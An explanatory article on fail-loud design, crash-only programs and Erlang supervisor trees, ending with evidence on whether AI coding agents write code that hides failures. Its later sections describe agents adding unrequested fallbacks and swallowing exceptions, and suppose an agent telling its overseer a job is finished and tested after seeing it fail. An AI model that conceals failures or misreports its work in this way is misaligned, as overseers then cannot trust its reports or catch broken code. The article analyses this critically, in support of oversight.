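# Fail-loud system design as a way to oversee software written by AI agents

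## What does it mean for a program to fail loudly?

A program fails loudly when it goes wrong and reports the problem at once, with its cause, to someone or something able to act on it. If it goes wrong but still appears to have succeeded, it has failed silently. Fail-loud design means writing software so that its failures are loud. Programmers have recommended it for decades. Raymond's *The Art of Unix Programming* (2003), a book on the customs of the Unix operating system's programmers, has a "Rule of Repair": repair what you can, and otherwise "fail noisily and as soon as possible".

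Failing loudly now also helps people oversee the work of coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps with little human direction. Some person or team, the overseer, is still answerable for what that software does, but has often not read the code and so depends on visible signs that something in it has broken.

### Faults, exceptions and fallbacks

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard definitions. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time. For example, a bug in a line that runs only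 on 29 February does no harm until that day.

Take a small job that a company might ask a coding agent to write. Every night it reads the day's invoices in euros, fetches the exchange rate from a bank, and saves the amounts in dollars to a file, which a payments program picks up in the morning. In Python, a widely used programming language, the core of it is short:

```python
rate = fetch_rate()          # asks the bank for dollars per euro
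for invoice in invoices:
    invoice.dollars = invoice.euros * rate
save(invoices)
```

If the bank's server does not answer one night, `fetch_rate` has no rate to return, so it raises an exception, a signal that an operation has failed. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* explains that Python then looks for code that catches exceptions of that type, starting around the failed call and moving outward. If it finds none, the program ends with an error message that gives the type of the exception and the lines that led to it. These four lines therefore stop before saving any figures.

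An agent with instructions to keep the job running might replace the first line with this:

```python
try:
    rate = fetch_rate()
    remember(rate)
except ConnectionError as error:
    rate, date = last_remembered_rate()
    alert(f"No rate from the bank ({error}). Used the rate of {date}.")
```

Using yesterday's rate is a fallback, a different way of producing a result when the first way fails. The AWS article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* distinguishes fallback from retry (asking the bank again) and from failover (asking a different copy of the bank's server). Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, partly because code that runs only when something else has broken is hard to test. Yesterday's rate is a fairly mild fallback, since the dollar amounts will be slightly off and the alert gives the reason.

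Or the agent might write this:

```python
try:
    rate = fetch_rate()
except Exception:
    rate = 1.0
# ... convert and save the invoices as before ...
print("ok")
```

Here `except Exception` catches almost anything that can go wrong, and the code beneath it neither solves the problem nor reports it. Programmers call this a swallowed exception. If a euro is worth 1.10 dollars, a bill for 10,000 euros goes out at 10,000 dollars instead of 11,000, and nothing about the figure looks odd. Without the last lines, which someone had to add, the job would have stopped with a message.

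*Error Scope on a Computational Grid* (Thain and Livny, 2002) calls a result like this one an implicit error, meaning a false result that a routine presents as valid, such as 2 for the square root of 3. An explicit error is a result that tells the caller the routine could not do what was asked. The paper's first design principle is that a program must not produce an implicit error because it has received an explicit one. Implicit errors take a lot of work to find, since the search usually means repeating all or part of the computation. To catch the rate of 1.0, an accountant would have to look up the true rate and redo the sums.

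Exceptions cover only those failures that some piece of code detects. Suppose the bank's server does answer, but sends 110 where it should have sent 1.10. Nothing raises an exception, and every version of the job above multiplies by 110 and finishes normally. For such cases Shore (2004), in *Fail Fast*, recommends assertions, small checks that fail at once if a condition does not hold:

```python
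if not 0.5 < rate < 2.0:
    raise ValueError(f"Implausible rate from the bank: {rate}")
```

The wording of the message matters too. Shore compares "result was null", which repeats the condition that failed, with a message that names the missing setting and the file where it should have been. A programmer can act on the second message without reproducing the problem first.

### Stopping and telling

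The versions of the invoice job differ in whether the job stops, and also in whether anybody learns of the problem. These are separate choices. The taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues likewise classes failures by what happens to the service (wrong content, wrong timing, a halt) and, independently, by whether the system signals the failure to its users. Crossing the two choices gives four combinations:

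| | Tell | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The job ends with an error that names the cause. No dollar amounts go out. | The job ends without saving anything, and the scheduler records a normal finish. |
| Carry on | The job uses yesterday's rate and alerts the overseer. | The job uses a rate of 1.0 and reports "ok". |

It is easy to accidentally write a program that stops and hides the failure, because the code only has to catch the exception and return. The first sign of trouble is then a missing file in the morning. That is probably less harmful than the rate of 1.0, because somebody will eventually look for a missing file but may not notice that a file contains wrong data.

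The term "silent failure" can mislead because sources use it differently. Avižienis and colleagues use it only for a system that delivers no output at all. OpenAI's prompting guide for its Codex coding models uses it more broadly, and under "No silent failures" it forbids code that returns early on invalid input without a log entry or a notification. The broader sense is the useful one for an overseer, and it covers everything in the right-hand column of the table.

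Everything in the left-hand column is loud, including the version that carries on. Advice on the subject tends to blur the difference between failing loudly and stopping. Shore describes a batch-processing program that catches an error in one transaction, pages the system administrator and continues with the next, although his slogan that software should fail "immediately and visibly" sounds like a demand to stop. The program exits only when the part that supplies the transactions fails. The invoice job could follow the same pattern. If one invoice is garbled, the job can set it aside, report it and convert the rest. If an exchange rate is missing, none of the invoices can be converted correctly, so the job has to stop or find a substitute rate.

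"Robustness" usually refers to the bottom row. Shore describes people who try to make software robust by working around problems automatically, and he objects that such programs "fail slowly", in strange ways and long after the original mistake. He argues that software that fails fast ends up more robust because its bugs come to light sooner. *Basics of the Unix Philosophy*, a chapter of Raymond's book, defines robust software more neutrally, as software that performs well under unexpected conditions as well as normal ones. These definitions don't help much with instructing an agent. A manager who asks for a "robust" invoice job has asked for one that keeps running when something goes wrong, but hasn't said whether it should report the problem. A job that uses yesterday's rate and sends an alert meets the request, but on a careless reading, so does a job that uses a rate of 1.0 and reports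 "ok".

The same chapter contains a Rule of Silence, under which a program with nothing surprising to report should print nothing. This rule and the rule about failing noisily depend on each other. An overseer can take silence as good news only if the program reliably reports its failures.

### Fail-stop, fail open, fail closed, fail stale

Engineers have shorter names for some of these behaviours. "Fail-stop" comes from research on computer hardware. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described a processor that halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible. A year later Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), required three properties of it:

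- The processor halts rather than make an erroneous change that other processors could see.
- Any other processor can detect that it has halted.
- Part of its storage survives the failure and stays readable, so that another processor can take over the work.

The second property means that others can detect when a fail-stop component has halted. Avižienis and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any system whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. Schneider's definition suits oversight better, because a halt that nobody can detect belongs in the right-hand column of the table.

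Schneider also pointed out that real processors do not behave this way, and that no finite amount of hardware can guarantee it, because enough failures at once could disable the checks. His approximation tolerates up to *k* failures. It runs the same program on *k* + 1 processors and keeps 2*k* + 1 copies of the stored data, each on its own processor. Whenever the program writes to storage, the storage processors compare the requests and order a halt if the requests differ. Tolerating one failure therefore takes two copies of the running program and three of the data. Ordinary software rarely has that much checking, and it can stop only on the errors it detects.

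The other three names are common among people who run online services. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) puts them in an order of preference. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, and one of its filters detects bots. If the filter receives new data that it cannot read, it should fail stale, which means it keeps using the old data. If it has no usable old data, it should fail open, which means it lets all traffic through unchecked. A component that fails closed refuses the traffic instead. Cloudflare's engineers chose between open and closed case by case, depending on whether reduced service was better than none.

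Whether a component should fail open or fail closed depends on what it protects. A bot filter that fails open lets in some bots, but if a password check does the same, anyone can get in. *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, groups this kind of mistake under "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions".

If the invoice job uses yesterday's rate, it fails stale, and if it stops, it comes close to failing closed. Using a rate of 1.0 resembles failing open, because the invoices pass through the conversion step unconverted. All three terms describe what happens to the work. Whether to alert someone is a separate decision, and a service that has been failing stale for a month without an alert is failing silently.

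### Who needs to know

An error report can be prompt and accurate but still go to the wrong person. Thain and Livny found this out with Condor, a system that runs people's programs on a pool of computers with many different owners. When they added support for Java, they took care to pass on every error. Almost any failure in any component then sent the job back to its user with an error message, even if the cause was a machine's owner mistyping the location of the Java libraries. Each time, users had to investigate whether the fault was in their own program or the machine it ran on. They wanted to see only the bugs in their own programs.

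Thain and Livny concluded that an error should go to whatever manages the part of the system that the error invalidates. For example, the code that asked for a file should handle the error if the file is missing, while the system running the job should handle a broken Java installation, since it can try another machine. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* applies similar reasoning to a function that copies files. If the function quietly retries for an hour, the program that called it cannot switch to a second server that would have worked immediately.

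A failure can be loud to one recipient and silent to another. The failed rate fetch has three possible recipients. The customer can do nothing with a connection error and at most needs to know that the invoice will be late. The payments program cannot interpret an English sentence, so it needs the failure in a form it can test, such as a missing file or the numeric code a program returns when it exits. The overseer needs to know the cause. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which presents a method for auditing AI-generated code, gives an example in which a function fails to store data, writes a warning to a log and returns the status "ok" to the code that called it. The calling code proceeds as if the data were safe, and the log helps only if somebody reads it. Parris calls the missing property "failure truthfulness", which means that a system's outputs accurately represent whether it has succeeded or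 failed internally.

### Software that nobody has read closely

People wrote code that swallowed exceptions long before coding agents existed, but agents produce more code, and people read a smaller share of it. OpenAI describes its Codex models as able to work autonomously for hours, and overseers cannot review everything that such sessions produce. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking an agent to group the pages of a wiki by topic, which is usually done with the Louvain method, a procedure for finding clusters in a network. In his experience, agents usually add a cruder fallback that nobody requested, such as sorting the pages alphabetically, and a careless user may not know which method produced the result. People who use agents to try out ideas typically do not check the code line by line, so they may judge an idea by the performance of its fallback.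 In its guide, OpenAI calls such code "success-shaped fallbacks" and instructs the model not to write it.

An agent's report on its own work is a second place where a failure can disappear, because the report can be wrong even if the program is sound. For example, an agent might run the invoice job once, be the only one to see it fail loudly with the connection error, and then tell the overseer that the job is finished and tested.

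Reporting a failure usually causes little disruption, though someone has to attend to the alert. Stopping the program can be much more disruptive. If the invoice job halts, no bills go out that morning, so using a day-old exchange rate and sending an alert seems better, at least until the currency moves sharply or people stop reading the alerts. Other programs serve customers continuously, and some control machines in which a halt can kill people. Designers therefore have to decide when a visible failure is better than uninterrupted service.

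## How do crash-only programs and supervisor trees work?

Crash-only programs and supervisor trees both build on the idea that stopping a program does little harm if it is running again before anyone notices. A component that runs into trouble crashes at once, and other software restarts it from a clean state. Engineers developed these designs for telephone equipment and large websites, long before coding agents existed, to get dependable service out of code they knew contained bugs.

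### Why a restart often helps

Much of the reasoning goes back to Jim Gray of Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) described how a simple fault could take down a large conventional system for ninety minutes. An operator took about three minutes to decide on a restart and five more to save a copy of the system's state for later analysis. The operating system and the database were back by minute 17, but the terminal network took until minute 70, and users needed another twenty minutes to resume their work. Such systems failed about once every two weeks.

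Gray's measure of service was availability:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Availability is MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR), where MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR is the mean time to repair. A system that fails once every two weeks and takes 90 minutes to recover is available about 99.6% of the time. If it recovered in one second instead, its availability would be above 99.9999%, so fast repair can make up for a lot of bugs.

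Tandem shortened its repair times by running programs as pairs of processes (a process is a running program with its own memory). Each process had to be "fail-fast", meaning it either worked correctly or detected the fault, signalled it and stopped. Programmers achieved this by routinely checking inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, much as Shore recommends doing with assertions. When one process of a pair stopped, the other took over within milliseconds.

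Gray conjectured that the second process usually does not fail in the same way, even though it runs the same code, because most faults left in production software are transient. If the program starts afresh and retries the operation, the operation will probably succeed. He called such faults Heisenbugs, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because they tend to vanish when a programmer looks for them. He called faults that occur every time Bohrbugs, because they are solid, like Bohr's model of the atom. He argued that testing and years of use remove the Bohrbugs, and that the remaining faults depend on rare coincidences, such as storage filling up at a bad moment or two processes touching the same data in an unlucky order. By the time the program retries, the circumstances are slightly different.

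His direct evidence was one small experiment, in which he went through the error logs of the spooler, a program made up of fail-fast processes, on several dozen Tandem systems. Of 132 software faults, only one also brought down the process that took over. But the logs contain only faults that some process detected, so a spooler that garbled a document without failing any of its own checks would not have appeared in them.

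Gray also analysed the system failures that customers reported over seven months. More than 2,000 systems had 166 failures, an average of one per system every 7.8 years, although he thought customers reported only about half. He excluded some failures, mostly recurring problems with new products. Mistakes in administration and maintenance accounted for 42% of the rest, software for 25% and hardware for 18%. He guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code still contained several thousand bugs, so most of them evidently did not bring a system down.

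A restart also has to deal with half-finished work. In the simplest kind of process pair, the second process starts with no record of what the first was doing, and the database may contain half of an update. Gray's solution was the transaction, a group of operations that either all take effect or have no effect at all. The system cancels any transactions the failed process left open and runs them again from their original input. This works even if the process loses all its state, as long as the database is preserved.

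### The rules of crash-only design

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) describes an extreme form of this approach, in which a program can be stopped only by crashing it and started only by running its recovery procedure. Candea and Fox reasoned that a program has to survive crashes anyway, since nobody can prevent them all, so an orderly shutdown is just a second mechanism to write and maintain. A clean reboot isn't reliably faster, either. In a casual comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to reboot cleanly and 48 seconds to come back from a crash.

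Recovery code is usually among the least reliable code in a system, because it runs rarely and the failures that trigger it are hard to reproduce in testing. In a crash-only program it runs at every start, so its bugs are more likely to show up. The crash comes from outside the program, for example through the Unix command `kill -9`, which ends a process without running any of the process's own code. This method therefore works even on a program that has hung or whose data no longer makes sense.

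Crashing a program at an arbitrary moment is safe only if its designers have prepared for it. Candea and Fox's first rule is to keep all data that must survive a crash in dedicated stores, such as databases, so that the rest of the program holds only data it can safely lose. The stores must be crash-only too, or crashing them would be unsafe. Many databases survive a crash without losing data but take a long time to recover. The original design of the Postgres database avoided this delay by adding new data to the end of a log and never overwriting the old. After a crash, it only had to mark the unfinished transactions as cancelled.

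Something outside the components must also enforce their isolation from one another. Each component can run in its own operating-system process or in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. A faulty component then cannot overwrite another component's memory, and a recovery program can restart it without restarting the others.

Every call from one component to another has a time limit. If no answer arrives in time, the caller assumes that the other component has failed and reports the failure to a recovery agent (an ordinary program, not an AI), which can crash and restart the component. This turns a hang, which might otherwise go on indefinitely, into something close to a fail-stop failure. The caller may be wrong, since the other component may only be slow, but restarts are meant to be quick enough that a needless one does little harm.

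Components in a crash-only system lease resources such as memory, processor time and storage for a limited period and must keep renewing the lease, because a crashed component cannot give them back. Candea and Fox give the example of a free e-mail service that renews a six-month lease on a customer's data at each login and can delete the data once the lease runs out. They require every lease and time limit to be finite.

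Finally, each request includes all the information needed to process it, so that a freshly started component can pick it up. This includes how long the request remains valid and whether it is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Converting the night's invoices at a given exchange rate is idempotent because a second run overwrites the file with the same figures, but charging a customer's card is not, because a second run takes the money again. Programmers can often make such an operation idempotent by numbering the requests, so that the receiver ignores any it has already processed. Otherwise the system has to undo the first attempt, compensate for it or tolerate an inconsistency.

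While a component restarts, its callers receive an exception with an estimated wait time, after which they resend their requests. The estimates vary between callers because simultaneous retries could crash the component again, and the number of attempts is limited. If a request has expired or is not safe to repeat, the failure passes up the chain of callers until one of them can resubmit the work or the user gets an error. In most cases, the user should notice a short delay at worst.

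Candea and Fox limited their crash-only proposal to Internet services that handle many short tasks. They expected it to make the services somewhat slower, and they knew of no existing system that followed all its rules.

### The microreboot experiment

In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004) converted an auction website modelled on eBay into a crash-only program called eBid, then deliberately made it fail. It ran on JBoss, a program that hosts Java applications, and consisted of small components for tasks such as placing a bid or searching by region. The researchers added a command to microreboot a component, which means destroying and recreating it while the others keep running. Typically, 500 simulated customers used the site at once, pausing for an average of seven seconds between clicks.

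Two detectors watched for failures. The simpler one looked for network errors, error codes and words such as "failed" in the returned pages. The other also sent each request to a second, healthy copy of the site and compared the answers. Only this comparison could catch failures that produced no error, such as a change in the dollar amount of a bid. A recovery manager then tried the smallest restart first, beginning with the suspect components and moving on to the web front end, the whole application, the Java process and finally the operating system. If none of this helped, or if the same failure kept coming back, it notified a human administrator.

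The team found no published study of the faults in such systems, so they asked colleagues in industry which ones were common. The table gives the worst case for most of the faults they injected.

| Injected fault | Restart needed | Database repair by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, infinite loop, memory leak in the application, or passing exception | Component | No |
| Empty or invalid value in the database keys, the directory of components or the transaction settings | Component | No |
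| Plausible but wrong value in any of those three places | Component | Yes |
| Empty or invalid value in the customers' session data | Web front end | No |
| Plausible but wrong value in the session data | Web front end | Yes |
| Random bit flips in the memory or registers of the process | Java process | Yes |
| Memory leak outside the Java process | Operating system | No |

The rows about wrong values matter most for oversight. An empty value generally raises an exception as soon as some code uses it. A plausible wrong value, such as the swapped identity numbers of two users, raises no exception, and the program can go on to write bad records to the database. The researchers planted plausible wrong values in five parts of the running application, and all five cases needed manual repair, while none of the empty or invalid values in the same places did. In the cases that needed repair, restarting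 the whole Java process helped no more than restarting a component.

For failures that a restart could cure, a microreboot brought a component or group of components back in 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, while restarting the Java process took 19 seconds. In the main comparison, the team injected three faults, ten minutes apart. Customers had 11,752 failed requests when the manager restarted the Java process each time and 233 when it used microreboots, a 98% reduction. The site also kept serving requests that did not need the faulty component.

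Restarts that disrupt few requests also make false alarms tolerable. A microreboot caused 78 failed requests on average, and a process restart caused 3,917. Forty-nine needless microreboots followed by a useful one would therefore cause about 3,900 failed requests, no more than a single process restart triggered by a correct alarm.

Retries hid many of the remaining failures from customers. Restarting the component for browsing categories normally caused 20 failed requests. Asking the customer's software to try again in two seconds cut this to 8, and also delaying the restart by 0.2 seconds so that some requests could finish cut it to zero. The crash-only design kept session data on separate machines, which raised the average response time from about 15 to 28 milliseconds but hardly changed throughput.

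These numbers measure how quickly the site recovered after a failure was detected. Failures were easy to detect in this experiment because the simulated customers reported every one they saw, which real customers' browsers do not do. For the faults in the table, the researchers also had a known-good copy of the site for comparison. An operator would presumably not have a copy without the bug, or they would already be running it.

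### Erlang and its supervisors

Supervisor trees come from the telephone industry. In the 1980s the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson was looking for better ways to program telephone equipment, and one result was the programming language Erlang. Joe Armstrong, who led much of the early work, described Erlang in his doctoral thesis, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (2003). He assumes that large programs will always ship with errors and asks how they can still behave reasonably.

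His answer starts with isolation. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that affect each other only by sending messages. In most conventional languages, parts of a program that run at the same time share memory, so an error in one can corrupt the data of another. Erlang's processes are also fail-fast, like Gray's. Two headings in the thesis sum up the approach to errors: "Let some other process fix the error" and "Let it crash". Worker processes do the work, and supervisors handle their failures. This separation makes sense because a failing process may be unable to repair itself, which is also why Candea and Fox crash components from outside.

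A supervisor can manage other supervisors as well as workers, forming a tree. Erlang's programming guide *Supervisor Behaviour* describes what a supervisor can do when one of its processes ends. Suppose the invoice job were a permanent service with three processes, started in this order: one fetches the exchange rate, one converts the invoices and one writes the file.

- Under `one_for_one`, the supervisor restarts only the process that crashed. This suits processes that do not depend on each other.
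- Under `one_for_all`, it stops the other processes too and restarts all of them. This suits processes that cannot work with a partner that has lost its memory.
- Under `rest_for_one`, it restarts the crashed process and those that started after it. If the converter crashes, the writer restarts as well and the rate fetcher carries on.

The programmer also chooses when a supervisor restarts a process that has ended. The supervisor always restarts a "permanent" process, never restarts a "temporary" one, and restarts a "transient" one only if it ended abnormally. The transient setting would suit a job that runs once a night and then finishes.

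Erlang's standard library provides the restart logic, so programmers supply only a list of processes and a few settings. This keeps the part that must be correct fairly small. If a worker has a bug, the supervisor can restart it, but there is no comparable safeguard against a bug in the supervisor, in the language's own machinery or in the store that holds the data. Tandem's application programmers could similarly write ordinary code in languages such as Cobol, while the people who wrote the operating system's core and the transaction mechanism still had to do the difficult work of programming process pairs. Candea and colleagues want to leave data management to the specialists who write databases, because application programmers are often inexperienced. An overseer who cannot read everything a coding agent produces could sensibly start with the supervisor settings and the code that writes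 to the database.

Armstrong's main example is the AXD301, a telephone switch that Ericsson first delivered in 1998. By 2003 it contained more than 1.7 million lines of Erlang, and he writes that it is "thought to be one of the most reliable products ever made by Ericsson". The switch shows that a company can build and sell a large system this way, but it is much weaker evidence that supervisors made the system reliable. Armstrong, one of Erlang's creators, is reporting the switch's reputation, and nobody built the same switch in another language for comparison. Ericsson started the project after an earlier one, the AXE-N, had collapsed, but two projects differ in many ways besides their programming language. Ericsson banned Erlang for new products in 1998, but that isn't evidence that the language was unreliable. According to Armstrong, the main reason was that the company preferred to buy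 software technology rather than produce it.

### When a supervisor gives up

Restarting is pointless if the process crashes again every time for the same reason. Each Erlang supervisor therefore has a limit, which the programmer sets with two numbers:

```erlang
#{strategy => one_for_one, intensity => 3, period => 60}
```

This supervisor allows three restarts in any 60 seconds. If a fourth crash occurs in that time, it stops all its processes and then itself. The supervisor above it then either restarts it or stops too, so the failure can move up the tree until the whole application stops.

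Suppose a supervisor allows three restarts per minute, and the process that fetches exchange rates crashes every 10 seconds. The supervisor restarts it at 10, 20 and 30 seconds. The crash at 40 seconds would require a fourth restart within the minute, so the supervisor stops restarting the process and passes the failure to the supervisor above it.

Now suppose the process crashes every 25 seconds. Four crashes span 75 seconds, so any 60-second period contains at most three, and the supervisor never reaches its limit. It restarts the process 3,456 times a day for as long as the machine runs and never escalates the failure. With these settings, the same happens with any fault that causes crashes at regular intervals of more than 20 seconds.

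Passing a failure upward does not guarantee that it reaches a person either. Suppose the higher supervisor has the same limit of three restarts in 60 seconds, and the process crashes every 10 seconds. The lower supervisor gives up after 40 seconds, the higher one restarts it with its restart count back at zero, and it gives up again 40 seconds later. The higher supervisor sees at most two failures in any minute, so it keeps restarting the lower one indefinitely. If its limit were three restarts in ten minutes, it would give up at the fourth failure, after 160 seconds and sixteen crashes.

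Erlang's guide warns that a limit of ten restarts per second lets a process crash ten times a second forever, "filling your logs with crash reports until someone intervenes manually". It suggests choosing the limit's time period so that the logs fill slowly enough for people to notice the failures and fix them. For systems that nobody watches, such as embedded devices, it suggests allowing perhaps one restart a minute before the supervisor gives up. The guide says the default, one restart in five seconds, is safe for most systems but needs tuning.

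### Who learns of the crash?

A crash in a supervisor tree is a loud failure to the supervisor, but by design, users should barely notice it. The overseer may not notice it either. If a process crashes every 25 seconds, the log records every crash, but the service still works and no alarm goes off. Unless somebody reads the crash reports, the one person who could have the bug fixed won't know about it.

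Candea and colleagues guarded against this by having their recovery manager notify a human about recurring failures as well as incurable ones. They stress that a restart lets people restore service before they investigate the cause, but does not remove the need to find it. An Erlang team could get a similar effect by counting restarts over a whole day, since 3,456 restarts would stand out even though they never triggered the supervisor's limit.

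People may not investigate a fault once the system has recovered. Gray reported that most Tandem customers were slow to install corrections, because every change carries risk, and relied on fault tolerance to protect them until the next major release. But an internal study found that a high percentage of outages came from known bugs for which corrections were available. Candea and colleagues mention that some of the largest American financial companies rebooted their Java servers daily to recover leaked memory and other resources. In their own test, restarting leaky components whenever memory ran low led to 1,383 failed requests in half an hour, against 11,915 with full restarts. Having fewer failures is better for customers, but it also takes away much of the pressure to repair the leak.

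### How many bugs does a restart cure?

Everything so far depends on Gray's conjecture that most remaining bugs are transient. University of Michigan researchers Chandra and Chen checked it against the bug logs of the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database. *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) reports that only 5% to 15% of the bugs were Heisenbugs, and that other studies had found between 5% and 29%. Most of the rest were mistakes at the edges of what the programmers had tested, such as one that made an older version of Apache crash whenever it received a very long web address.

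These figures are far lower than Gray's 131 out of 132, though they do not measure quite the same thing. Gray counted faults as they occurred on running machines, whereas a bug log contains what people chose to report, and they are probably less likely to report a crash they cannot reproduce. The software also differed. Gray limited his conjecture to programs that had gone through design reviews, several rounds of testing and months or years of use. Lowell and colleagues suggest that developers of less critical software tolerate a surprising number of Bohrbugs. Code that an AI agent has just written has usually had far less review, testing and use than Tandem's, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to it.

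Lowell and colleagues also examined a second assumption, that a faulty program stops before it damages the data it will recover from. They studied recovery systems that periodically save a program's complete state and restore it after a crash, with no help from the programmer. Such a system must save often enough that the restored program doesn't contradict what the user has already seen, for example by showing a coin toss as heads before the crash and tails after recovery. It must also not save once a crash has become inevitable, or the restored program will crash again.

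To see how often the demands conflict, the researchers planted errors in a text editor, nvi, and in a later version of Postgres. They used seven types of error, such as deleted instructions and off-by-one conditions, and collected about 50 crashes for each type. In 37% of nvi's crashes and 33% of Postgres's, the recovery system had saved the program's state after the error took effect, and recovery failed. The share varied greatly with the type of error, and was 83% for nvi and 92% for Postgres with flipped bits in one area of memory, but 4% and 6% with uninitialised variables.

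They then combined the two results. If at most 15% of bugs are transient, and recovery succeeds in at most 65% of the crashes those bugs cause, it can succeed in only about 10% of all application crashes. They call it somewhat questionable to apply bug statistics from three programs to two others. Recovery worked much better for operating-system faults, failing after 15% of crashes for nvi and 3% for Postgres. Two years later, Chandra and Chen (2002) compared several types of recovery system in *The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State*. They again found that general-purpose recovery worked well for operating-system faults, but it worked poorly for application faults because saving the state often preserved the corruption.

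Candea and colleagues have a good answer to part of this problem. The Michigan systems saved everything in the program's memory, including any corrupted data. A crash-only program discards its working memory when it restarts and keeps only what is in the dedicated stores, which can check the data they receive and sometimes repair it. A restart would therefore remove much of the corruption that kept nvi from recovering.

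A retry also has to achieve less in a crash-only system. The Michigan researchers counted a recovery as successful only if the program could go on to complete its work, but for a website it is often enough if everybody else's work continues. A restart doesn't help the person who sends Apache a fatally long address, and the cap on retries means that this request eventually ends in an error, but the other visitors still get their pages. So a restart can be worthwhile even for a Bohrbug, as long as only a few requests trigger it.

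Neither reply covers a program that produces wrong results and keeps running. In the experiments with nvi and Postgres, 7% to 9% of the runs ended in incorrect output without any crash. Candea and Fox acknowledge that their design does not handle data errors. They suggest adding known techniques such as triple redundancy, which compares three copies of a component much as Schneider's scheme does. This helps when hardware fails, but it is of little use against a bug if all three copies run the same program. As Gray noted of processes that run in step, the copies will execute the bug together and fail in exactly the same way.

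Lowell and colleagues recommend that programs crash as soon as possible after an error takes effect, and that they check their data for consistency often, especially just before saving it. Swallowing an exception prevents the crash, and supervisors can protect agent-written software only from failures that reach them. When the invoice job carries on with a rate of 1.0, no process crashes, so the supervisor has nothing to restart and the crash log stays empty. The plausibility check on the rate would not catch the error either, because 1.0 lies within its limits.

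## Do coding agents write programs that hide failures?

Supervisors and crash logs can only handle failures that surface, so it matters how often agents write code that suppresses them. Agents certainly write some such code, and in the most direct comparison so far, their files swallowed exceptions more often than files written by people. But the size of the difference is uncertain, and a much larger study offers little support for a difference. Nearly all the evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier.

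### What the AIRA scanner looks for

Failure truthfulness, as Parris defines it, is separate from correctness. An invoice job that falls back on a rate of 1.0 when the bank's server is down hides the failure on those nights but produces correct figures on all others. Tests that cover only nights when the server is up will pass, and a reviewer who asks whether the code works will conclude that it does.

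Parris wrote a scanner to find such code by analysing programs without running them. It applies fixed rules to Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. The scanner performs 13 of AIRA's 15 checks, and a human reviewer has to do the other two. One check looks for functions that return a success value after a critical operation has failed. Others look for programs that catch an error during start-up and continue anyway, audit records that can be lost while the program keeps running, and retries of operations that are not safe to repeat.

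The scanner uses rules of thumb to rate the severity of each finding. The rating is high if the code clearly conceals a failure, medium if the code is ambiguous in a risky way, and low if it contains scattered fallbacks that may be acceptable in context.

### 955 files against 955

The AI-attributed files came from AIDev, a collection of agents' contributions to public projects. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), its creators gathered it from GitHub in 2025, so agents wrote the files in that year or earlier. For the human group, Parris collected 1,636 files from pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), excluding any with signs of AI involvement. He then matched the two groups by language and file size, taking at most four human files from any one project. This left 955 files in each group.

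The AI-attributed files had 415 high-severity findings and the human files had 231, or 0.435 and 0.242 per file, a ratio of 1.8. The gap was smaller for medium-severity findings (716 against 617), and the low-severity counts were nearly equal (65 and 66). In an earlier pilot with 300 files on each side, the AI-attributed files had only 1.3 times as many high-severity findings, and the human files had more medium-severity findings (195 against 148).

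| High-severity findings per file | Pilot: AI | Pilot: human | Main study: AI | Main study: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| All three | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.435 | 0.242 |

In the pilot, the whole excess came from JavaScript. The two groups were level in Python, and people did worse in TypeScript, although one human file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings there. Without that file, the human rate for TypeScript drops to 0.10. Parris is probably right that the TypeScript result was a fluke, since the human files in that language came from only six projects. But he removed an outlier only from the human files, and one bad file can move these averages a lot.

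The main study drew its human files from 279 projects, compared with 21 in the pilot, and AI-attributed code did worse in all three languages. However, the Python rate was 0.11 in one set of AI-attributed files and 0.293 in the other, although both sets came from AIDev and the human rate hardly changed. The largest relative gap in the main study, a factor of 2.27 for Python, therefore depends heavily on which agent-written files were sampled.

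The results for individual checks are more informative. Parris published comparisons for six of them, and the counts appear to be the number of files that failed.

| Check | What it flags | Pilot: AI / human | Main study: AI / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception handling | Exceptions that code swallows or neutralises | 61 / 43 | 263 / 185 |
| Environment safety | Safeguards that are weaker in test versions | 6 / 8 | 23 / 13 |
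| Background tasks | Work that runs with nothing supervising it | 15 / 28 | 80 / 96 |
| Confidence representation | Degraded output that carries no warning | 11 / 7 | 43 / 45 |
| Fallback control | Fallbacks scattered through the code | 14 / 12 | 33 / 35 |
| Return contracts | Empty results that could mean "none" or "failed" | 7 / 9 | 30 / 32 |

Exception handling was the only check on which agents did clearly worse in both studies. AI-attributed files failed it 1.4 times as often as human files each time, with rates of 28% and 19% in the main study. People did worse on background tasks in both studies, and the other checks were close or changed direction. A scanner biased against the style of AI code would probably have shown a gap on every check. But agents did not use more fallbacks than people, which is surprising if they have a general tendency to keep programs running. Parris gives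 no comparison for the check on false success values, which most closely matches his own idea of the problem.

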